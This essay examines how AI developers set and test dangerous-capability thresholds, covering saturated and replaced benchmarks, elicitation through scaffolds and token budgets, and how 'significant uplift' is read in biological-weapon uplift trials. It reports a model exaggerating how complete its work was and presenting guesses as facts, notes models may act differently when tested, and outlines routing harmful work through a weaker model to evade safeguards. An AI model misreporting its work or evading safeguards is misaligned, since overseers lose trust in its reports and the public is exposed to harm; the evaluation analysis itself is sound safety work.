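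By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped running the old tasks for this purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, explains that the results were no longer a significant part of the company's decisions. Anthropic now relied most on the experience of its staff, who had used the model extensively before release and found it far from able to replace them. They reported, for example, that it presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored key instructions.

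| Model | Automated research tasks | Staff evidence | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Second suite at 0.604, just above the 0.6 cutoff | 18 mostly heavy users, with a rule for reading their answers | None central to the decision |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | First suite near its ceiling, second at 0.613 | 16 employees, five of whom Anthropic contacted again | Pace of model improvement, held with low confidence |
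| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | First suite described as saturated | Survey and examples of shortcomings | Capability trend |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Old tasks not run | Daily use and recorded shortcomings | CoBench, capability trend, internal measures of research speed, METR's tests |

Anthropic acknowledged that the change had a drawback. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from very low in February to low in August, and it expressed less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had saturated and there were early signs that research might be speeding up. In September, it still concluded that the model had not met the threshold.

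Anthropic's capability index deals with changing tests more directly. It combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from exam scoring. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests if enough of the tests overlap. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the index, with a confidence interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 159.46, which is within that interval.

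Anthropic recalculates the whole index each time it adds models or tests, which is a form of reweighting. Scores for older models shift slightly, though Anthropic reports that the shifts are well within the error bars. The index is useful for tracking general progress, but no score on it corresponds to replacing a researcher.

### CoBench and the problems that were left out

Anthropic's closest replacement for the old task suites is CoBench, which it introduced in its August 2026 risk report. The model being tested gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified.

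This test is much closer to real work at Anthropic than speeding up a short piece of code, but it still covers only one part of that work. A model could be excellent at diagnosing faults and still be unable to choose a research direction or manage a vague project for a week, which were the main gaps that employees identified in Opus 4.6. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% and possibly much more, so a lower score is evidence that a model can't replace them, but a higher score wouldn't prove that it can.

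The scores in the August report were well below that level. A review by thezvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists them as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably.

The filter makes the test more useful for comparing new models. If every model solves a problem, including it only pushes all the scores up. But the filter also changes what a score means. Suppose the original collection had 100 problems and Anthropic removed 60 of them. A model that solves all 60 of the removed problems and 62.8% of the other 40 would score about 85% on the original collection. The general formula is:

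score on all problems = f + (1 − f) × filtered score

Here f is the share of problems removed, and the formula assumes that the model would solve all the removed problems. With 60% removed, Anthropic's reference level of 85% on the filtered test corresponds to 94% on the full collection. The 60% is invented, but the example shows why Model 2's score of 62.8%, which covers only the harder problems that remained, should not be read as the share of ordinary debugging work it can do. Keeping the 85% level while filtering more heavily would also raise the effective threshold.

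Filtering with Mythos Preview's results should put that model at a disadvantage, because it gets no credit for the problems it was best at, while a later model loses nothing if it fails on one of them. Mythos Preview still scored higher than Mythos 5, which Anthropic described at its June release as the most capable model it had trained. CoBench evidently measures something other than general ability, or is sensitive to how models approach its problems.

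Anthropic found a similar oddity in September, when Mythos 5.1 scored a little below Claude Opus 5 on a slightly larger set of problems, even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the newer model might run shorter investigations with the same computing budget, but did not think this affected the absolute score much. An error of a few points would also be small compared with the 22-point gap between Model 2 and the reference level.

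Anthropic warned that the September scores were not directly comparable with those from August because the set of problems had grown, though it expected the effect to be small. The test is meant to track progress towards a fixed level, so its scores should be comparable over time. Anthropic could have kept them comparable with little extra work by also publishing scores on the original problems.

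### OpenAI's reasons for dropping a coding test

Developers may drop a test for reasons other than saturation. In 2025 OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as part of its evidence on AI self-improvement, its counterpart to Anthropic's threshold, but later stopped using the test because it no longer trusted the scores.

One problem was contamination, which happens when test material ends up in a model's training data. SWE-bench's tasks come from public software projects that many AI developers train on. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could, for at least some tasks, reproduce either the original human fix or specific details of the task description word for word.

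The other problem was faulty marking. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which examines flaws in coding benchmarks, gives an example in which the instructions show an output with one leading space but the hidden check requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Programmers on real software projects wrote many of these checks to confirm one particular change, not to recognise every correct solution.

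Contamination lowers the effective threshold by inflating scores, while faulty marking raises it and can make a model look safer than it is. For example, if correct answers are marked wrong on 10 of 45 problems and the cutoff is half of the total, a model has to solve 64% of the other 35 to reach it.

Anthropic's use of the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 could have been affected in either direction. Opus 4.6's score of 21 out of 45 is weak evidence that it lacked an ability unless someone has checked how many of the other 24 problems were fair. OpenAI's decision to drop the test was therefore reasonable, whichever way it moved the threshold. What evidence replaces the test, and what score would concern the developer, matter more.

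New tests can also count against a developer. OpenAI's further tests on Astra, for example, turned an uncertain result into a declared crossing.

### Should developers commit to their tests in advance?

Anthropic's policy deliberately leaves the tests open, and the company's own history is a good argument for doing so. Anthropic could have written either of two 2025 tests into the policy. Opus 4.5 would have met AI R&D-4 under a rule based on 0.6 on the second task suite, although none of the 18 surveyed employees believed it had crossed the threshold. Even Mythos Preview would not have triggered a rule based on 90% on the compiler task. The two rules would have disagreed across at least three models, and Anthropic would have had to follow whichever one it had chosen.

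Fixed tests also encourage developers to train models for them, even if nobody intends to cheat. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release, the model did particularly well at speeding up the training of a small language model. According to Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that the company had optimised the model's training for similar tasks. A well-known test becomes less informative as developers get better at preparing models for it.

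The objection is that a developer free to choose its evidence can always find some reason why a model has not really crossed the threshold. Reviewing the August risk report, thezvi no longer expects developers to follow their thresholds literally. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, thezvi expects the developer to change the threshold or find a way around it, and if a model seems dangerous but technically falls short, to treat it as though it had crossed. On this view, developers might still make sensible decisions, but outsiders would be relying on their judgement rather than the commitment.

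In a review, thezvi argues that a developer should honour a threshold even when it thinks a crossing "should not count", because launches create pressure to rationalise. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since nobody would adopt a strict rule that could never be loosened, but he thinks the bar for relaxing them should be much higher, especially when a particular model is waiting for a decision.

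Both sides can accept that tests will need replacing, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences of a bad test until it is replaced. With a binding test, the developer may have to pay for safeguards that a harmless model does not need, whereas a non-binding test exposes the public to the risk that the developer explains away a real warning. The case for binding tests is strongest where the safeguards are affordable, because a false alarm then does less damage. It is weaker where a false alarm could stop a company's work for months, because the company then has a strong reason not to commit at all.

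A developer could also commit to a procedure rather than a permanent test. Before testing each model, it could publish the tests it will use, the cutoffs and the results that would change its conclusion. It could revise the list for the next model but not for the current one. Anthropic came close to this with the survey on Opus 4.5, which had a numerical rule for ruling out the threshold, but it warned that both were likely to change.

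### Telling a better test from an easier one

A harder test raises the effective threshold if the cutoff stays the same, but the cutoff can change too, so the difficulty of the questions alone is little evidence of whether a replacement is stricter. The most direct way to compare the two tests is to run both on the same models, and developers can then set the new cutoff to match the old one. This works only while models still get clearly different scores on the old test. Once several models score 98 or 99, developers can't work out which new score corresponds to the old cutoff. They therefore need to start running the replacement before scores on the original saturate.

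Anthropic has published results for Mythos Preview on both the old task suite and CoBench, but the model had already saturated most of the old suite. Results from one model near the ceiling are not enough to work out how scores on the two tests correspond. The 85% level on CoBench is a new judgement about what it would take to replace a researcher, and nobody can check it against the 0.6 cutoff on the old suite.

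A better test should also fix a known weakness in the old one. CoBench does this reasonably well, because it replaces artificial tasks with problems that Anthropic's engineers faced. The Opus 4.6 survey also filled a gap in the suites by asking employees to judge whether the model could handle long and ambiguous projects, but it measured those abilities crudely. METR recommended using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an answer such as "less than 1%" or letting people give any percentage. These changes would have taken little effort and made the survey much more informative.

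The timing of the cutoff also matters, because one chosen before anyone has seen the scores is harder to adjust to suit a particular model. Anthropic published the 85% level in the same report as the first CoBench scores, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the level before seeing the scores. The level was already public by the time of Mythos 5.1 in September. If Anthropic keeps both the level and the problems fixed, each later result will be a more convincing test of its judgement.

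The same checks are harder to apply to the evidence on research speed. Under the second route to the threshold, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. It redacts many of its measures from public reports because it considers them sensitive, and it acknowledges that they lag behind events. If Anthropic replaced one of these redacted measures with an easier one, most readers could not tell.

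## How much can weak elicitation hide?

A model can get very different scores on the same test depending on how testers run it. In one experiment from 2026, changing the software around a model shifted its accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. In another, much larger computing budgets raised average scores by about 12 points on two benchmarks, but by at most slightly more than a point on three others. Weak elicitation can therefore keep a capable model below a cutoff, but the size of the effect varies too much for a standard correction.

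### What testers can change

The prompt is the simplest thing to change. A model may fail a test because the question was ambiguous, or because it gave the right answer in a format that the grading program didn't recognise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on testing practice, recommends repeated runs with varied prompts, so that a score doesn't depend on one phrasing.

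A model's scaffold, the agent software around it, matters most when a threshold describes a model acting by itself. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a "tool-augmented model", and OpenAI judged that Astra met it "with the right tools and access". Tests without those tools would have shown little about whether Astra had reached that level.

Measured success also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model completes a task in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The higher figure is more realistic if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a computer knows when they are in, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one is correct.

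Testers usually measure the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the budget runs out, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the model was making progress.

Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. Suppose a model could correctly answer 70% of the questions on a biology test but refuses 30% of all the questions at random. It would score 49%. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

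Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it on examples of the task. OpenAI matches how hard it tries to draw out a model's abilities to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it plans to release. This approach makes sense while a model stays on the company's servers, but a thief who stole the weights could fine-tune them too, so tests without fine-tuning might underestimate what the thief could do.

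Finally, test results can depend on the version of the model, because developers often test a model before they finish training it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). A developer that tested only an early version could miss a similar improvement.

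Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### The same model with different software

In 2024, METR found that better elicitation made a much larger difference on some agent tasks than moving to a newer version of the model, according to *Frontier Lag*. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five newer models with three kinds of agent software on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, planned three attempts at each, and published predictions in advance.

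In the first scaffold, the model alternated between reasoning and acting in a simple loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

At the harder level, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds at this level, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Only Anthropic's models did better with the planner-actor-rater design than with the simple loop. A developer that keeps using a scaffold because it worked well for one model may therefore get much less out of the next one.

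The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs affected by a software defect, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which might explain part of the gap. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the results don't show how much the scaffold would matter at the settings developers say they use. Even so, 14 points is larger than many of the differences between successive models.

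Good agent software takes skilled work, and even a specialist evaluator doesn't give every model the same effort. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of the length of tasks AI can complete, and did less for the others.

### Larger computing budgets

McFadyen and colleagues kept the agent software fixed and changed the token budget. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and gave each attempt between 5 and 30 million tokens. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they received only confirmation that the software had saved it.

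| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
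| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, because resubmitting an answer also uses tokens, so adding them would be wrong. The FrontierMath result is also rough, because it covers only 12 problems and the spread around the average gain was almost as large as the gain itself.

Larger token budgets do help with programming. The gains on the software benchmarks are small here because evaluators already use large budgets for them, so most of the benefit comes below the budget where this comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this and related research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

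On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when models learned whether their answers were correct and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller gain may be overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The larger gains are therefore most relevant to attackers who can check whether an attempt worked.

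In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the average gain is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the model would score about 17.5% in a test that stopped at 10 million tokens. If the developer's cutoff were 20%, the model would not pass it until about 14 million tokens.

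These larger tests were fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent an average of about $10 per attempt and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at every task in a 71-task suite, the size of one of AISI's cyber test suites, would cost about $3,550 per model. A company that spends vastly more on training can afford this. Harder tests cost more. On a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens.

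### Why fixed budgets hide more in newer models

AISI's results imply that a fixed token budget makes models fail the longest tasks first. It found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. The relationship is loose and comes only from software and cybersecurity tasks.

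One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a threshold describes work that takes people days or weeks, a model's failure with 10 million tokens is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

Newer models also make better use of large token budgets. AISI measures this with a time horizon, which here means the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the upward trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

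A developer can run the same test on every model and still understate each new model's capabilities by a larger margin. As this elicitation gap widens, the effective threshold rises.

A common shortcut, described by the Frontier Model Forum, is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. Giving both models the same small budget can hide most of the new model's advantage, even though the comparison looks fair. Running both at several budgets would reveal it.

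### How hard should testers try?

More elicitation doesn't always make a test more accurate. Some thresholds concern novices, and a score that took experts three weeks of tuning may overstate what a novice could get from the model. A test should match the people in the threat model, including their skills and money.

But a lack of skill is a poor reason to keep the computing budget small. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator, who only has to pay for the extra tokens. A novice can also download agent software that they lack the skill to build.

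Money is a more sensible limit. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% of them work, a success costs $200. The cost per success usually falls as the budget per attempt grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to hopeless attempts. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That would avoid waste, but a well-funded attacker might pay more than the minimum for a success, so a test for such attackers should allow a larger budget per attempt.

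The cybersecurity results can't be assumed to hold for the biological weapons thresholds, where it is much harder to tell what weak elicitation hides. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, but laboratory work gives slower and noisier feedback. Longer attempts barely raised scores on HealthBench, but it tests medical conversations, which may be weak evidence of how well a model could guide a novice through an experiment.

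### What the companies promise

Of the three companies, OpenAI makes the most detailed promises about how it sets up its tests. It says it accounts for uncertainty about elicitation in its assessments, but it doesn't say how many points or how much extra computing it allows for that uncertainty. It also monitors new techniques and reassesses its tests "as needed".

Anthropic once had more specific rules. Its 2023 policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation, alongside the sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024, the company replaced both rules with requirements to match the efforts expected of attackers and to estimate informally how later research would improve a model's performance. The current policy sets neither an elicitation rule nor a safety margin, but Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case that a model is dangerous.

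Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. This is a reasonable objection to the 1% rule, because a developer could spend the required amount on poor agent software. However, an auditor could at least have checked how much the company spent, which is much easier than checking whether it made a "significant effort".

Google DeepMind's framework asks only for "appropriate" tools and computing, and its alert thresholds provide a safety margin of unstated size.

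A developer could more usefully promise to test each model at several token budgets, publish the scores, and keep raising the budget until the scores level off. This would not commit it to one method forever. In AISI's example, the scores would be about 5% at 2 million tokens, 17.5% at 10 million and 30% at 50 million. If the trend continued, the model would reach 42.5% at 250 million. A developer with a cutoff of 40% would then know that a fivefold increase in budget might take the model past it, even though its highest measured score was 30%.

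AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive tests from those of cheaper ones, and on defining the smallest budget that gives an informative result. Both would make such a promise easier to keep.

### Do companies elicit too little?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies underestimate their models' capabilities and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. For example, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the gap between the two testers' scores for that model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

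When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but the original tests were still a bad reason to believe it was safe.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to give the model several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic and OpenAI later allowed only one attempt on such tasks.

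These examples are cherry-picked, as Stein-Perlman acknowledges, because the companies hadn't published enough for a systematic analysis. They show that large errors happened, but not how common they were.

The companies partly answer the criticism in their documents. Anthropic noted that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. That might be a good explanation, but Stein-Perlman wanted the company to say what the differences were. Google's recalculation corrected the problem with its own test. OpenAI accepts the general point in its framework by treating its results as a lower bound.

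A commenter on the post objected that tests rarely require a model to remember things for a long time or learn on the job, so a high score may exaggerate how useful the model would be in practice. This could offset some of the under-elicitation, but the two errors have different causes, and a developer has no reason to assume they cancel out.

The models in these examples are several generations old, so the numbers are weak evidence of how large the gap is in late 2026. There are also signs that testing has become more thorough, such as OpenAI's further tests of Astra and the outside testing described in Anthropic's September system card and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon.

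The complaint about disclosure remains more relevant than the individual examples. In March 2026, AISI wrote that some organisations reported their limits on tokens, time and cost, but that the practice was still inconsistent. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, while Anthropic requires its risk reports to include evaluations and their results. Neither policy lists token budgets, the number of attempts or the time spent on agent software among the required information. A company can therefore publish everything it promised without giving outsiders enough information to estimate how much capability its tests missed.

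### What happens after release

Even excellent elicitation becomes outdated. A developer tests a model at release with the best software and a realistic budget, but people may use it for a year or more. During that time they can find better prompts, build better tools and buy tokens more cheaply.

Suppose the price of tokens falls to a fifth. An attacker with the same amount of money can now afford five times as many tokens, which adds about 12.5 points in AISI's example. The model and the score in its system card are the same, but a model that was safely below the cutoff at a realistic budget might now be above it.

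Newer models can also improve older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote agent software for weaker models without changing their weights. Across 72 runs, the software produced large and reliable gains, and more capable models generally did better at writing it. The stronger model worked out the structure of a task once and built it into the software, so the weaker model only had to handle what remained.

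If the threshold is about what a person can do with the older model and the tools available, it matters little that some of the new ability arguably belongs to the stronger model. An attacker with access to the stronger model might use it directly, but its safeguards could block a harmful request and still allow a harmless-looking request for better agent software. The attacker could then use that software with an older model that has weaker protections.

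The same process makes an unchanged test less realistic for each new model. A budget fixed in dollars would at least buy more tokens as they became cheaper, but it wouldn't account for better software.

Developers can respond by retesting released models. OpenAI's framework covers new deployments and significant changes to existing ones, such as letting users fine-tune a model. Better software built by someone else doesn't clearly count as either, so a new assessment would depend mainly on OpenAI's promise to reassess as needed.

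Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after a set period of accumulated improvements to a model. In 2024, it extended the period from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Anthropic can now update old results in its regular risk reports, but its policy doesn't require it to rerun the tests with newer tools.

Retesting is most useful when the developer can still act on the result. If an older model turns out to be more capable than expected, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model from its own service. It can't do this with copies of weights it has already released. For those models, the safety margin has to allow from the start for later improvements.

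## How do readings of "significant uplift" and similar terms decide the outcome?

Suppose 2% of novices can complete a dangerous task with internet search, and 6% can complete it with an AI model. The model triples the success rate, but it adds only four percentage points, and 94% of novices still fail. If a policy covers models that "significantly help" novices, people can accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

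The answer also depends on what the new model is compared with. If 4% of novices succeed with an older AI model, the new one adds only two percentage points. The table applies six possible readings of "significant" to the same result.

| Reading of "significant" | Compared with internet search (2%) | Compared with an older AI model (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least twice the success rate | Crossed (3 times) | Not crossed (1.5 times) |
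| At least five times the success rate | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| At least 3 points more | Crossed (4 points) | Not crossed (2 points) |
| At least 10 points more | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Statistically significant with 100 people per group | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Statistically significant with 2,000 people per group | Crossed | Crossed |

The last two rows show that statistical significance is a poor definition of significant help because it depends on how many people the developer recruits. A developer could avoid finding that a model crossed the threshold by running a small study. Ratios and percentage points are better definitions. A ratio shows how much the model multiplies an existing danger, and percentage points show how many more attacks would succeed. If 50 people attempted an attack, an increase of four percentage points would mean two more successes.

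### Who is being helped, and compared with what?

Developers don't agree on who counts as a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Participants in the biology section needed at least one college-level life sciences course but could not have finished a life sciences degree. A biology graduate would therefore be too qualified for Amazon's study but fits Anthropic's example of someone with a basic technical background.

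Using more qualified participants could raise or lower the measured uplift. They do better without the model, which leaves less room for improvement, but they may also gain more from it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its mistakes. A study of complete beginners could therefore understate how much the model helps a science graduate.

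The choice of baseline matters even more over several generations of models. Suppose 2% of novices succeed with internet search, and each new model multiplies the success rate by 1.5. After four models, about 10% succeed, five times the original rate. A developer that compares each model with internet search finds a doubling at the second model, but one that compares each model with the previous model never finds a doubling.

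It is reasonable to compare a model with its predecessor to measure how much the release adds to the danger. But a threshold is supposed to mark the point at which the total danger becomes unacceptable, which requires a fixed baseline. Keeping the baseline fixed is hard because ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group a traditional search engine, but no study can fully recreate the internet of 2021 for people who have since learned to work with AI.

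An Anthropic trial from April 2026 compared results both with a control group and between models. Participants wrote virology protocols, and hugobowne reports that average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic setup of Mythos Preview, about 2.5 times as high. People assisted by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people assisted by Opus 4.6, a reduction of about a third, which sounds like a much smaller effect.

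### How much uplift is too much?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a developer. They also recommend testing the AI alone to find out whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on the model's answer.

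The ratio can't be calculated when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because that would mean dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as infinite uplift and as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. That is sensible if the task was impossible before, but in a small study the lack of successes could easily be luck. If none of 50 people succeed, the true success rate could still be almost 6%.

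Anthropic measured uplift as a ratio in its trial for Claude Opus 4, described in the model's May 2025 system card. People with basic scientific backgrounds had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The control group scored an average of 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4.

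Anthropic had estimated that total uplift of at least five times would bring significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was slightly below the 2.8 limit, and Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The same scores look quite different under the other readings. Opus 4 added 38 percentage points, which is a large gain, but its uplift was only 1.5 times when measured against the Sonnet 4 group. The control score and the Opus 4 score also each had a margin of error of 13 points. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the data alone could not show whether the model was above or below 2.8.

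A fivefold improvement was also impossible on this test, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. A developer that waited for a ratio of 5 on a test like this would never declare the threshold crossed. Anthropic's fivefold figure referred to total uplift over the whole route to a weapon, so comparing it with the trial requires assumptions about the other steps.

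### Good plans and failed experiments

Uplift studies often test written plans because doing so is fairly cheap and safe, but a novice with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. The research group Active Site tested hands-on work in a randomised trial from June to August 2025, soon after the release of Opus 4. It assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together represented a common virology workflow.

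Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its biggest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

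People could reasonably read this trial as evidence for or against significant uplift. A rough calculation from the completion counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift in finishing the workflow, but little evidence either way about a twofold one. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 28% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

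Small improvements can also compound. If an attacker had to complete three tasks in a row, and AI made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, the attacker would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The trial's completion rates showed no sign of this, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed the effect.

Larger trials would help but quickly become expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. If 2% of people succeed without AI, such a trial needs about 220 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 620 to detect a threefold one. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to show that any remaining effect is small enough to be safe, which is much harder than failing to find a difference.

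The written and laboratory trials measured different parts of an attack. Suppose an attack needs both an adequate plan and successful laboratory work, and that the Opus 4 trial's scores are the chances of an adequate plan, which is a generous simplification. If 6% of people succeed in the laboratory with or without AI, AI raises the overall success rate from 1.5% to 3.8%. The attack becomes 2.5 times as likely to work, but the increase is only 2.3 percentage points. The laboratory trial is therefore a strong reason to doubt that many novices would succeed, but it doesn't show that better plans are harmless. An attacker who can hire someone with laboratory experience would benefit from the plan and avoid most of the laboratory difficulty.

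Even a single study of written plans can support two answers, depending on what "significant help" means. Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with AI sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but they confirmed material uplift only for radiological threats, one of four areas. The model therefore gave significant help only in that area if the term means improving novices' plans by more than a set standard, but sometimes gave it in other areas too if the term means providing expert-quality instructions.

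They also distinguish between writing a plan with AI from the start and using AI to improve an existing plan. To measure the latter, they had one group write plans without the model on the first day and revise them with it on the next. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so this comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work.

### When does a model replace an expert?

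Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons uses the phrase "functionally substitute" rather than "significantly help". A model meets it if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons, so that a well-resourced team could do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic suggests that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes.

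This is more specific, but "substitute" still needs interpreting. In September 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

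If "scarce expertise" meant ordinary specialist knowledge, the result would be a serious warning that the model could replace it. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario. But the threshold refers to world-leading specialists, and the exercise didn't include any for comparison. Under either reading, five teams working on one crop disease are too few to settle the question.

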